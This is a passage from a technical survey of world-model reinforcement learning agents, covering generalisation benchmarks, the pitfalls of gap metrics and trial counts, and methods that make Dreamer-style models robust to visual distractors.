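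MR.Q is model-free in that it neither plans nor trains on imagined steps, but it learns its representation by predicting what a world model would predict. Its strong results are consistent with the DreamerV3 ablation and the Dreamer 4 comparison, in which learning to predict improved the representation before any training on imagined steps. The case for using the predictions themselves is stronger in Minecraft, where imagination training nearly doubled the rate of obtaining iron pickaxes. Kim and colleagues did not test V-Simba on Minecraft or Atari.

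### What the benchmarks keep the same

All of these scores come from conditions very close to those of training. Each Control Suite task keeps the same camera, background, lighting and physics, and only details such as the body's starting position vary. Atari games keep the same graphics and rules. DreamerV3's Atari 100k score comes from the same episodes that supplied its training data, while the other five agents in the preprint's comparison were scored on separate test episodes.

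DreamerV3's return of 961 on the Control Suite's walking task therefore shows that it learned to walk within its budget, but not whether it would still walk on a floor of another colour. An agent that relied on the floor's exact shade would score just as well, because the shade never changes in this benchmark. Results with moving backgrounds, covered in a later section, show that such reliance is a practical concern.

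ProcGen varies more, generating new levels with different layouts and visual details. Hafner and colleagues let the agents train on an unlimited supply of these levels, so an agent cannot simply memorise them, but every level still comes from the generator it trained on. DreamerV3's lead over the best model-free agent shrinks to 66.0 against 64.9. The result also depends heavily on the game, with DreamerV3 leading 23.8 to 13.4 in Plunder but trailing 8.6 to 31.3 in Bigfish. The preprint's DreamerV3 scores come from a single training run per game.

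Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new world, so an agent that finds diamonds must generalise to arrangements of forests, lakes and mountains it has not seen before. But in every world, trees have the same textures, blocks break according to the same rules, and a pickaxe has the same recipe.

The Dreamer 4 paper includes one test that does change the look of the game. Hafner and colleagues first trained the model only on recordings of the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It generated poor video from starting frames in the Nether, a region full of lava and red blocks. They then added recordings, without the players' actions, of the Nether and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers. The model then got 76% to 80% of the benefit of full action data when predicting the effects of actions in these regions, depending on the measure of image similarity. It could apply what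 it had learned about actions in the Overworld, but only after training on video of the new regions.

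## What counts as generalisation, and how is it tested?

A robot that walks well in front of one background may fall in front of another, in stronger gravity, or when the camera image is noisy. Papers call success in any of these cases "generalisation" or "robustness". A result is clear only if the paper specifies what changed between training and testing and what stayed the same.

### The visual generalisation gap

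The simplest case changes only how the scene looks. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a family of partially observable Markov decision processes:

$$\mathcal{M}(\Omega) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, P, R, \Omega)$$

All members of the family share the hidden states $\mathcal{S}$, the actions $\mathcal{A}$, the possible images $\mathcal{O}$, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward $R(s,a)$. They differ only in the observation function $\Omega$, which gives a probability distribution over images for each hidden state. For the walking robot, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the positions and speeds of its joints. One $\Omega$ renders the robot on a grey floor, and another renders it in the same pose on a blue floor.

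Let $J_\Omega(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when its images come from $\Omega$. The visual generalisation gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\Omega_{\text{train}}}(\pi) - J_{\Omega_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

and a policy generalises visually if this gap is below some small threshold $\varepsilon$. The definition does not set a value for $\varepsilon$. Benchmarks estimate each $J$ by averaging the return or success rate over a number of test episodes.

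Because physics and reward stay the same, the best action in each hidden state stays the same. An agent that still recognised the state correctly could act as before, so any drop in performance comes from perception.

This reasoning holds only if the new image shows everything the agent needs. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) includes a "blind" test in which the camera faces backwards and the robot is out of view. The physics is unchanged, but no policy could keep its score. A smaller camera change can also hide a leg or an object, and then part of the gap comes from missing information that no training method could recover.

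### Contextual decision processes

If the robot becomes heavier, the transition probabilities change too. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, treat this case as a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context $c$, such as gravity, friction or the mass of a load:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{M_c\}_{c \sim p_{\mathcal{C}}}, \qquad M_c = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T_c, R_c, \rho_c)$$

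The context can change the transition function $T_c$, the reward $R_c$ and the distribution of starting states $\rho_c$, but it need not change all three. For example, moving the goal changes the reward but not the physics, and a hidden-parameter Markov decision process varies the physics under a fixed reward function. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* also lets the context influence the images, so the visual family above is the special case in which the context changes only the images. The context usually stays fixed for a whole episode, or changes much more slowly than the state, as when a joint wears out.

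The corresponding gap compares average returns over training contexts and test contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J_c(\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{eval}}}\big[J_c(\pi)\big]$$

This gap is harder to interpret than the visual one, because new physics can make the task itself harder. A robot with weak motors may be unable to reach the target speed under any policy. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* therefore trains a separate expert agent in each of several contexts and reports

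$$\frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

which has the same form as the human-normalised score for Atari. Suppose an agent's return falls from 900 to 540 when the robot carries a heavy load. If random play earns nothing and an expert trained with that load earns 600, the agent's normalised score is still 0.9, and most of the drop comes from the load. Where no expert exists for a test context, the study uses the one from the nearest context.

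An agent may be given the context or have to infer it. A robot with a load sensor can pass the mass to its policy as an extra input, but without the sensor, the agent has to infer the mass from how its body responds. Some contexts, such as gravity, can't be seen in a single frame, while others also change the image. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, a longer pole changes both the physics and the image, so either change could cause an agent with camera input to fail.

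Results also depend on how far the test contexts lie from the training contexts. A test is interpolation if the context falls inside the training range and extrapolation if it falls outside. When contexts vary in two parameters, such as pole length and gravity, one can be inside its training range while the other is outside.

### Five abilities called robustness

At least five different abilities share the name.

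| Ability | What differs at test time | Example with the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring familiar distractors | Nothing new in kind | Videos play behind the robot in training and in testing |
| Coping with unseen appearance | The observation function | The robot trains under a plain sky and is tested in front of a video |
| Coping with unseen physics | The transition function | The robot carries a heavier load |
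| Coping with uncovered states | The part of the state space the agent reaches | The robot lies on its back, but the data show only upright walking |
| Resisting corrupted images | The quality of the image | Blur, noise or a patch that blocks the view |

An agent trained with videos playing in the background gets evidence that they don't matter, because the reward is unrelated to them, while an agent trained under a plain sky gets no such evidence. Success with distractors seen during training therefore doesn't imply success with a new background.

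The abilities can also interact. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, trained agents on recordings and found that on many tasks, distractors reduced performance more when the recordings came from an expert than when they came from a mediocre policy. They expect that this is because the mediocre policy visited more kinds of states. On that explanation, an agent trained on expert recordings misreads an image, makes a mistake, and ends up in a state the expert never reached, where it does not know how to recover. The test of appearance then also partly measures how well the recordings cover the states an agent might reach.

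Unlike a change of appearance, corruption can destroy information. A leg may be invisible when something blocks it, but it is as easy to locate as before when only its colour changes. Corruption can also change from frame to frame, whereas stable-worldmodel, the test platform from Maes and colleagues, keeps a scene's colours, shapes and physical properties constant for the whole episode. This lets researchers trace a failure to one persistent change.

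### Zero-shot performance and adaptation

In a zero-shot test, the agent enters the new conditions without further training, while adaptation allows it to learn from data collected there. The two can be hard to tell apart in a results table. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) compare their zero-shot agent with PAD, a method that keeps adjusting its policy during deployment by self-supervision, which requires new images but no rewards.

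In a zero-shot test, the agent's memory can change while its network weights stay fixed. For example, a Dreamer agent trained under many strengths of gravity may infer the current strength from its first few steps and adjust its gait. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* counts this as zero-shot. Dreamer 4's predictions for the Nether were not zero-shot, because the model had trained on video from that region.

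An agent can also encounter the test conditions during training. One of Hansen and Wang's baselines uses domain randomisation, which means training in deliberately varied scenes, and draws its colours from the same distribution as the colour test. The test therefore measures how well this baseline handles familiar variation, even though the baseline learns nothing further during the test.

### Benchmarks that train on clean scenes

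The Distracting Control Suite adds three kinds of visual change to six DeepMind Control Suite tasks without changing the physics. It moves the camera, recolours objects, and replaces the background with frames from up to 60 videos. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strong these changes are. At 0.1, each of the camera's angles can change by up to 9 degrees, and its distance ranges from 0.95 to 1.15 times the original. The changes can stay fixed during an episode or vary from frame to frame.

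In one of Stone and colleagues' experiments with this suite, agents train on clean images and encounter distractions only at test time. In another, distractions are present in both phases, and a further test uses 30 videos the agents have not seen. The suite's standard "easy" and "medium" benchmarks combine all three kinds of change during training as well. A score reported only as "on the Distracting Control Suite" could therefore measure either of the first two abilities in the table above.

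In Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark, agents train in one fixed scene on each of five Control Suite tasks. Two of the four test sets randomise the colours of the background, floor and robot, one mildly and the other strongly. The other two use natural videos, which replace only the sky in the easy version and the whole background, including the floor, in the hard one.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a fixed training scene but covers a wider range of tasks: walking robots, robot arms, robot hands, driving and indoor navigation. It varies appearance, lighting, camera position, scene structure and the robot's body. The last two go beyond appearance, because a car trained on highways has to make different manoeuvres in tunnels and roundabouts, and a policy trained on one robot arm has to control another that moves differently. An average over all five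 categories would mix visual generalisation with changes in physics and coverage.

The same problem arises with *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. LIBERO-Plus changes seven things in the test episodes: camera, lighting, background, object layout, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, and image noise. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, train on ordinary LIBERO and test only the camera, background, lighting and noise changes, so their average success rate is not comparable with an average over all seven.

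Models evaluated on the same test can also differ in their training data. *ROCKET* (2026) describes the expert demonstrations in LIBERO-Plus, which cover a wider range of objects and layouts than the original LIBERO. A model trained on these demonstrations is exposed to more variation than one trained on LIBERO alone.

### Benchmarks that train on varied scenes

ProcGen tests whether an agent can generalise from a limited number of game levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training on 500 levels on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one, and testing on the full range of levels the generator can produce. They use unlimited training levels, as DreamerV3's test does, only to measure how quickly an agent learns.

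They also show how a fixed training sequence can mislead. In one experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, roughly as in Atari, and became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the levels then came in random order, the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. With training levels drawn at random, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

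DMC-VB provides recorded data instead of an environment to practise in. Its datasets each contain 1 million steps from a walking or maze task, collected by policies ranging from random to expert. Distractors in the walking datasets are absent, static or moving. Test episodes use new backgrounds, colours and camera positions drawn from the same distribution as those in training. DMC-VB also records the simulator's true state at every step. Ortiz and colleagues train some policies on these states, which distractors cannot affect, and use those policies' scores as an upper bound for policies that work from images.

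### Benchmarks that leave the choice open

*CARL* (2021) introduced a library that adds contexts to existing environments, including simple control problems, simulated robots, games and RNA design. Researchers choose which parameters vary and set the ranges for training and testing, so a CARL score is hard to interpret without those ranges. *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, for example, trains on 100 sampled values of pole length or gravity in CartPole, and of motor strength or gravity for a walking robot.

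Stable-worldmodel similarly lets researchers vary visual, geometric and physical properties, either during training or only at test time. It also provides 11 filters that alter the finished image, including noise, blur and blocking patches, for environments whose internals researchers cannot edit, such as Atari games. Maes and colleagues also train on expert data and then test planning on trajectories from a random policy, which tests states missing from the training data without changing the appearance or physics. They list WorldTest, a 2025 evaluation framework, among recent attempts to standardise the testing of world models, but note that the training infrastructure around such frameworks is still fragmented.

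| Suite | Training scenes | What the test score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite | Clean or varied, depending on the experiment | Unseen appearance after clean training, mainly familiar distractors after varied training |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | One clean scene per task | Unseen appearance |
| RL-ViGen | One fixed scene per task | Unseen appearance, scene structures and robot bodies |
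| LIBERO-Plus | Usually ordinary LIBERO | Unseen appearance, layouts, starting poses and wording, plus image noise |
| ProcGen | 200 or 500 varied levels | New levels from the same generator |
| DMC-VB | Recordings with or without distractors | New examples of familiar distractors |
| CARL | Researcher's choice | Physics inside or outside the training range |
| stable-worldmodel | Researcher's choice | Any of the five abilities, depending on the set-up |

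### Why the gap alone can mislead

Suppose two agents learn to walk in front of a plain background and then take a test in front of a video.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the training scene | 900 | 550 |
| Score in the test scene | 500 | 500 |
| Gap | 400 | 50 |
| Relative drop | 44% | 9% |

Agents A and B do equally well in the new scene, and A does far better in the old one. Judged by the gap, however, B generalises eight times better, mainly because it scores lower in the old scene. An agent that lies still and earns 50 points in every scene has a gap of zero, so it meets the formal definition of visual generalisation for any $\varepsilon$.

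The same effect occurs in real benchmarks. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, the success rate of OpenVLA, a robot policy, fell from 76.5% to 1.1%, and the success rate of another policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. OpenVLA has the smaller gap, 75.4 points against 78.4, although it almost never succeeds after the change. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the gap is small in some ProcGen games only because agents do badly in both training and testing.

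The relative drop is 99% for OpenVLA and 83% for π0, which ranks these two policies correctly. It also helps when tasks have different scales, since losing 50 points is more serious for an agent that started with 100 than for one that started with 900. But it still ranks agent B higher in the invented example. A reader needs the absolute test score to judge how well an agent works in the new conditions, and the training score or relative drop to judge how much the change reduced its performance. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports both scores for its robot policy, with 98.2% on the original LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus.

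Averages can hide the difference between training and test performance. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) reports a mean over five settings of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, one of which is the training scene. An agent that scored 900 in the training scene and 500 in each of the four test settings would have a mean of 580. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* reports the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of a few unusual results, but in a robustness test the lowest quarter may contain the failures that matter most.

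The starting score also has to come from the same test as the final one. In the main comparison by Maes and colleagues, the world model DINO-WM solves 92% of trials on Push-T, a block-pushing task. In their table of changes to colour, size and shape, it solves only 20% before any change is made. Measuring the drop from 92% to a score in the second table would greatly exaggerate the effect of the changes.

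### How many trials are enough?

Suppose each agent's return in the invented example has a standard deviation of 250 across episodes. With ten episodes per scene, the standard error of a measured drop is about 112 points, so A's drop of 400 is clearly real, but B's drop of 50 could easily be chance. With 100 episodes per scene, the standard error is still about 35 points, too large to establish a drop of 50 at the usual 95% level.

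Testing a trained agent for more episodes does not show how much results vary between training runs. On the clean walking task in Stone and colleagues' tests, a model-free agent averaged 762 over five runs, with a standard error of 184. Four runs near 946 and one near 26 would produce those figures. In that case, testing only one of the four good runs, even for thousands of episodes, would not reveal that training sometimes fails.

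Success rates are also imprecise when there are few trials. If the true rate is 80%, 30 independent trials give a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) runs one trial on each of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, which narrows the margin to about 2 points for the overall score. The margin for each kind of change is wider because each covers fewer tasks. The paper also compares policies task by task. With one pretrained backbone, its method solved 71 camera-shifted tasks that the baseline failed, and failed nine that the baseline solved. With another backbone, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

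Choosing the best checkpoint can also inflate a score. Ortiz and colleagues test each agent over 30 episodes at every 20,000 training steps and report the best result over 400,000 steps. If an agent's true ability stayed constant, the best of 20 independent tests would exceed it by nearly two standard errors on average. Because every agent is scored this way, the inflation affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

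### Testing several changes at once

Tests that change one thing at a time can make an agent look more robust than it is. In the medium setting with moving distractions, one agent tested by Stone and colleagues kept 52% of its distraction-free score with camera changes, 91% with colour changes and 83% with video backgrounds. With all three together it kept 13%, compared with the 39% expected if the effects simply multiplied.

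Fei and colleagues propose a measure for such interactions between two changes $i$ and $j$. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Writing $Z$ for the sum of all four, their compositionality gap is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{s_{11}}{Z} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{Z^2}$$

The gap is zero when the relative effects multiply and negative when the two changes together do more harm than that. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the clean scene and 60% of the time with either change alone. Each change leaves it with two-thirds of its successes, so a success rate of 40% under both gives a gap of zero, while a rate of 20% gives −0.034. This measure has the same weakness as the other gaps: an agent that fails equally often under all four conditions also scores zero, so it too has to be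 reported with the success rates.

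## Why does irrelevant visual detail harm a world model, and what helps?

Distractors can greatly reduce a world-model agent's performance even when it trains with them. In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Dreamer on Cheetah Run, a Control Suite task. Its return was 746 in the plain scene but 100 when natural videos played behind the robot during training. The physics and the reward were the same, and the robot was still in view. Most explanations start with the reconstruction loss, although it is the loss DreamerV3 depends on most in clean scenes.

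### Every pixel counts equally

The reconstruction loss adds up the errors of all pixels, so an object influences the latent state in proportion to its area, regardless of how much the reward depends on it. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyShape, a test environment that shows a geometric shape in front of video frames in images of 64 × 64 pixels. The smallest triangle covers 53 of the 4,096 pixels, or 1.3%.

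Suppose colours run from 0 to 1, and a pixel's error is the sum of its squared errors in red, green and blue. The errors per pixel below are invented examples for two models, one that leaves out the triangle and one that replaces the video frame with a flat average colour.

| Part of the image | Pixels | Error per pixel if left out | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 53 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Video frame | 4,043 | 0.05 | 202.2 |

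Removing 8% of the background error lowers the loss by 16.2, more than drawing the whole triangle does. Even at the greatest possible contrast, an error of 3 per pixel, the triangle's total error would be only 159. If the reward depends on the triangle, the reward loss encourages the model to represent it, but only weakly where rewards are rare.

A plain background fills as many pixels as a video background, but it looks the same in every image, so the decoder can store it in its weights and the latent state does not need to carry it. When the background is a changing video, the latent state has to encode it again at every step, which uses up the limited capacity of the random part $z_t$.

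Zhang and colleagues tested what DreamerV3 retains in NoisyShape, where the agent's actions change the shape, its size and its colour, while its position and the background are random at every step. They trained small networks, called probes, to read these properties from the latent state. The probes identified the shape 69% of the time, but only 29% after 15 imagined steps, when guessing would give 25%. They could read the position almost exactly, although it is useless for predicting anything. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) reports a similar failure when DreamerV3 reconstructed images of robots in front of videos, where the decoder drew details of the background and left out the robot's body.

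Sun and colleagues add a second explanation, a conflict between two terms of Dreamer's loss. Let $I(s_t; x_t)$ be the mutual information between the latent state and the image, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and let $h(x_t)$ be the entropy of the image. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(x_t \mid s_t)] + h(x_t) \le I(s_t; x_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t] \ge I(s_t; x_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

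where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the encoder's output and the dynamics predictor's. Better reconstruction pushes information about the image into the latent state. A smaller divergence pushes out whatever the previous state and action could not predict. In a still scene the two hardly clash, because most changes in the image follow from the robot's action. With a video behind the robot, much of each new frame is unpredictable, and the KL term presses on all of it, including the news about the robot.

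To test this, they compared the gradients of the two terms on a walking task. In Dreamer and three related agents that reconstruct images, the gradients pointed in opposing directions more than half the time. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from one task and does not show how much of the lost return the conflict causes.

### Dropping reconstruction

The most direct remedy deletes the image term and trains the latent state on something else. *Dreaming*, an early example, uses a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

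$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{f(x_t, s_t)}{\sum_j f(x_j, s_t)}\right]$$

The function $f$ scores how well an image fits a latent state, and the sum runs over the true image and other images in the batch. Minimising the loss trains the model to pick out the true image. According to Burchi and Timofte, Dreaming applies this loss to predictions several steps ahead and to randomly altered copies of the images.

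The method assumes that the other images show different situations, which is often false early in training. A cheetah that has not yet learned to move looks the same for many steps, but the loss still pushes those identical images apart. Sun and colleagues also point out that InfoNCE raises the same mutual information as reconstruction. A video behind the robot helps identify the right image, so the loss encourages the encoder to keep it.

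DreamerPro compares images with learned cluster centres instead of with each other. It requires two randomly shifted copies of an image to have matching cluster assignments, which assumes that a small shift never changes anything important. A further loss uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to add information about time. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, found that without the shifts, DreamerPro collapses and performs about as badly as a Dreamer with no visual loss.

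MuDreamer needs no altered copies. Its latent state has to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, the return and the action that the agent has just taken:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(R^\lambda_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ stands for the encoder's features of the new image. The last term is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the model to recover an action from its visible effects. This gives the encoder a training signal when rewards are rare. MuDreamer assumes that every detail worth keeping either affects the return or reveals the action. It also needs batch normalisation, which rescales features across a batch, to stop them from collapsing to a constant on some tasks.

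Burchi and Timofte trained agents on 20 Control Suite tasks with videos of driving cars playing behind the robot, then tested them with driving videos they had not seen. MuDreamer's mean return was 517, compared with 445 for DreamerPro, 84 for DreamerV3 and 48 for random actions. One of the largest gains was on the task of catching a small ball in a cup, where DreamerV3 scored 28 and MuDreamer scored 905.

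MuDreamer still failed on several tasks that it can learn in a plain scene. With videos, its return fell from 884 to 5 on Hopper Stand, from 733 to 14 on Reacher Hard, and from 582 to 0 on the sparse-reward version of swinging up a pole. In the sparse-reward task, an agent that never reaches the reward has no return to predict, and DreamerPro scored only 18. A lack of reward cannot fully explain MuDreamer's failure on Hopper Stand, where DreamerPro reached 297.

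MInCo, the method of Sun and colleagues, compares two shifted copies of the same image and involves no other images, so it cannot push identical situations apart. If $e^1_t$ and $e^2_t$ are the features of the two copies and $g$ is a small network, the encoder maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(g(e^1_t), \mathrm{sg}(e^2_t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(g(e^2_t), \mathrm{sg}(e^1_t)\big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. An inverse dynamics loss directs the features towards the robot. The weight of the KL term starts between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ and grows during training, so that the encoder settles before the model concentrates on dynamics.

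Averaged over six tasks, MInCo's return fell only from 850 in plain scenes to 819 with videos, while Dreamer's fell from 809 to 255. The gain doesn't come only from removing the decoder, since the growing weight also clearly improved an ordinary Dreamer that still reconstructed images. But the starting weight and its growth rate depend on the task, so MInCo loses the convenience of DreamerV3's single fixed setting.

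R2-Dreamer dispenses with both the decoder and the shifted copies. It projects the latent state to a vector of the same length as the image features and computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of one and feature $j$ of the other across the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes the latent state match the image features. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages different features from repeating the same information and also prevents collapse.

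Morihira and colleagues tested R2-Dreamer on five tasks in which they had shrunk the important objects, for example a ball to a twelfth of its usual size. R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2 on these tasks, and adding random shifts made its results worse. It also trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for their own version of DreamerV3. The tests had plain backgrounds. The researchers suggested that the method might also cope with moving backgrounds, but left that to future work.

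Zhang and colleagues have since tried it, with mixed results. On Walker Walk, R2-Dreamer earned 936 when a video played in order behind the robot, but 158 when each step showed a random frame of the video. DreamerV3, with its decoder, earned 517 in the random case. Nothing in R2-Dreamer's loss refers to the task, so its robustness depends on how the distractor behaves over time. (Agents trained for 3 million steps with ordered video and 1 million with random frames, so the difference between the two conditions is not purely an effect of the video.)

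DreamerV3's ablation on clean tasks left open whether another dense target could replace pixels, and results from these agents suggest that one can. In plain scenes, MuDreamer averages 785 on 20 Control Suite tasks, about the same as the revised DreamerV3, and R2-Dreamer is also competitive. On the game Crafter, reconstruction-free agents did worse than Dreamer until *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched it by predicting continuous features of the next image.

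### Splitting the latent state

Another group of methods models the distractors, but in a part of the latent state that the policy does not receive. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) trains a task part $s^+_t$ and a distractor part $s^-_t$ that reconstruct the image together. Its loss encourages accurate reward predictions from $s^+_t$ and penalises them from $s^-_t$. An extra term trains $s^-_t$ to reconstruct the image on its own, so that it captures as much of the scene as possible.

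TIA assumes that the two parts evolve independently. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the TIA paper itself calls this assumption "too strong". The assumption would fail if a passer-by pushed the robot. A more practical weakness, according to *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), is that TIA needs carefully balanced loss weights. If they are poorly balanced, the two parts can swap roles, and the policy then receives the background.

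Denoised MDP sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward, and gives the policy only information that meets both criteria. It still reconstructs the image, and it restricts how the different kinds of information can influence each other. Freed and colleagues note that it cannot cleanly separate a distractor from the task when a common cause drives both.

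Both methods also struggle when the distractor looks like the robot. Wang and colleagues placed a recording of a second robot of the same kind in the image. The second robot covers few pixels, moves like the first, and differs only in ignoring the agent's commands. Their method, AD3, therefore infers an action $b_t$ for the distractor and gives each part of the latent state its own dynamics:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t) = p(s^+_{t+1} \mid s^+_t, a_t)\; p(s^-_{t+1} \mid s^-_t, b_t)$$

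One network receives two successive latent states and the agent's action, and outputs $b_t$ as a short discrete code. A second network has to predict the next latent state and the change in the image from the current state, the agent's action and the code. Since the agent's action already accounts for the robot's movement, the code has to account for the rest. The loss for the world model is then the same as for two Dreamers that share one image:

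$$-\ln p(x_t \mid s^+_t, s^-_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s^+_t) + \mathrm{KL}^+_t + \mathrm{KL}^-_t$$

Wang and colleagues tested how much the inferred actions matter by replacing them. When the distractor part received the agent's own actions, as in TIA, it swapped roles with the task part. When the distractor part received no actions, the task part kept nearly everything, including the second robot. The separation was almost perfect with the second robot's recorded actions, and nearly as good with the inferred ones.

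AD3 did well on all four tasks with either kind of distractor. Surprisingly, plain Dreamer was the runner-up with the second robot in view, ahead of TIA, Denoised MDP and a bisimulation method. Wang and colleagues suggest that Dreamer keeps all the useful information, whereas separating out distractors incorrectly discards some of it. AD3 could in principle lose information in the same way, because its equation also cannot represent a distractor that touches the robot.

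*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) describes a way to measure the degree of this kind of confusion. The method cuts target-like objects out of one recording, recolours them and pastes zero to eight of them into another, leaving the actions, the goal and the target's path unchanged.

StarWM, by Zhang and colleagues, divides the image by location before anything enters the latent state. An attention module weights each cell of an 8 × 8 grid to select the regions that go to the RSSM. A separate network reconstructs the rest, and the agent discards that network's output in imagination. Reconstruction gradients never reach the attention module, so they cannot train it to select a background just because it is large. The module learns from an inverse dynamics loss and a contrastive loss that favours content lasting from one frame to the next. A variant, StarWM-R, also trains the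 module to predict rewards.

The table shows mean returns over three runs. Iso-Dream++ is another method that splits the latent state by controllability.

| Agent | Walker Walk, ordered video | Walker Walk, random frames | Ball in cup, ordered video | Ball in cup, random frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 327 | 517 | 118 | 23 |
| Denoised MDP | 93 | 184 | 168 | 138 |
| Iso-Dream++ | 98 | 210 | 16 | 52 |
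| R2-Dreamer | 936 | 158 | 359 | 239 |
| StarWM | 905 | 851 | 114 | 98 |
| StarWM-R | 857 | 873 | 304 | 303 |

Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream++ do worse than the unmodified DreamerV3 on Walker Walk, which again suggests that separating relevant from irrelevant detail badly is worse than not separating them at all. StarWM handles both kinds of video on Walker Walk, but in the cup-and-ball task it loses track of the ball, because the ball moves only when the cup pulls it and so reveals little about the agent's last action. Predicting rewards raises StarWM's score on the cup-and-ball task to 304, still far below the 965 that DreamerV3 earns there in a plain scene.

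A world model can also separate controllable from uncontrollable features without a decoder. *CF-JEPA* (2026) does this in a JEPA model, so it uses no capacity to reconstruct pixels, and it plans towards a goal image with the controllable features alone. It assumes that all distractors are uncontrollable and that control requires only the controllable features. A moving obstacle would violate the second assumption, because the agent can't control it but has to avoid it.

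### Bisimulation

One way to avoid the trouble with the ball is to define relevance by the reward from the start. A bisimulation does this by grouping situations that, for each action the agent might take, yield the same reward and lead to the same groups afterwards. Two images of a robot in the same pose and moving at the same speed belong in the same group even if different videos play behind the robot.

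Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, turns this into a distance. For two situations $i$ and $j$ with latent states $s_i$ and $s_j$, the encoder minimises

$$\Big(\|s_i - s_j\| - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, D(P_i, P_j)\Big)^2$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the predicted distributions of the next latent state and $D$ is a distance between them. Situations end up close together if their rewards are similar now and their futures are similar too. The method needs informative rewards. If every reward in the data is zero, the loss has a perfect solution that maps everything to one point.

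Another problem is that measuring how far apart two futures are requires the distance measure that the encoder is still learning. DBC uses Euclidean distance instead, and Freed and colleagues attribute its poor results with unfamiliar distractors to this approximation.

HRSSM adds a bisimulation loss to DreamerV3 and hides random blocks of the video from the encoder, which has to match the features of the complete video. The masking relies on the hidden blocks being redundant, but it can cover a small object that matters. The bisimulation loss depends on the accuracy of the learned dynamics. According to Freed and colleagues, neither method is enough alone by HRSSM's own analysis, and nothing guarantees that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

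### How VIBES works

VIBES, which Freed and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids distances altogether. The name stands for Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States. It keeps Dreamer's imagination training and replaces the loss of the world model. The model maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ln \frac{p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p_{\psi^*}(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x_{<t}, a_{<t})} + \ln p_\theta(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

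where $\phi$ are the parameters of the encoder and $\theta$ those of the dynamics and reward models. The last term requires the latent state to predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next latent state. The dynamics model in the numerator receives only the previous latent state and action. (In practice it also has a recurrent memory of earlier latent states.) The network in the denominator, called the adversary, receives all earlier images and actions as well.

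In the ball and cup example, the reward depends on where the ball is, so the latent state has to record its position. If the encoder leaves out the ball's speed, the dynamics model cannot accurately predict where the ball will be next, while the adversary can infer the speed from earlier images and predicts better. That gap lowers $\mathcal{L}$, and the encoder can close it by adding the speed to the latent state.

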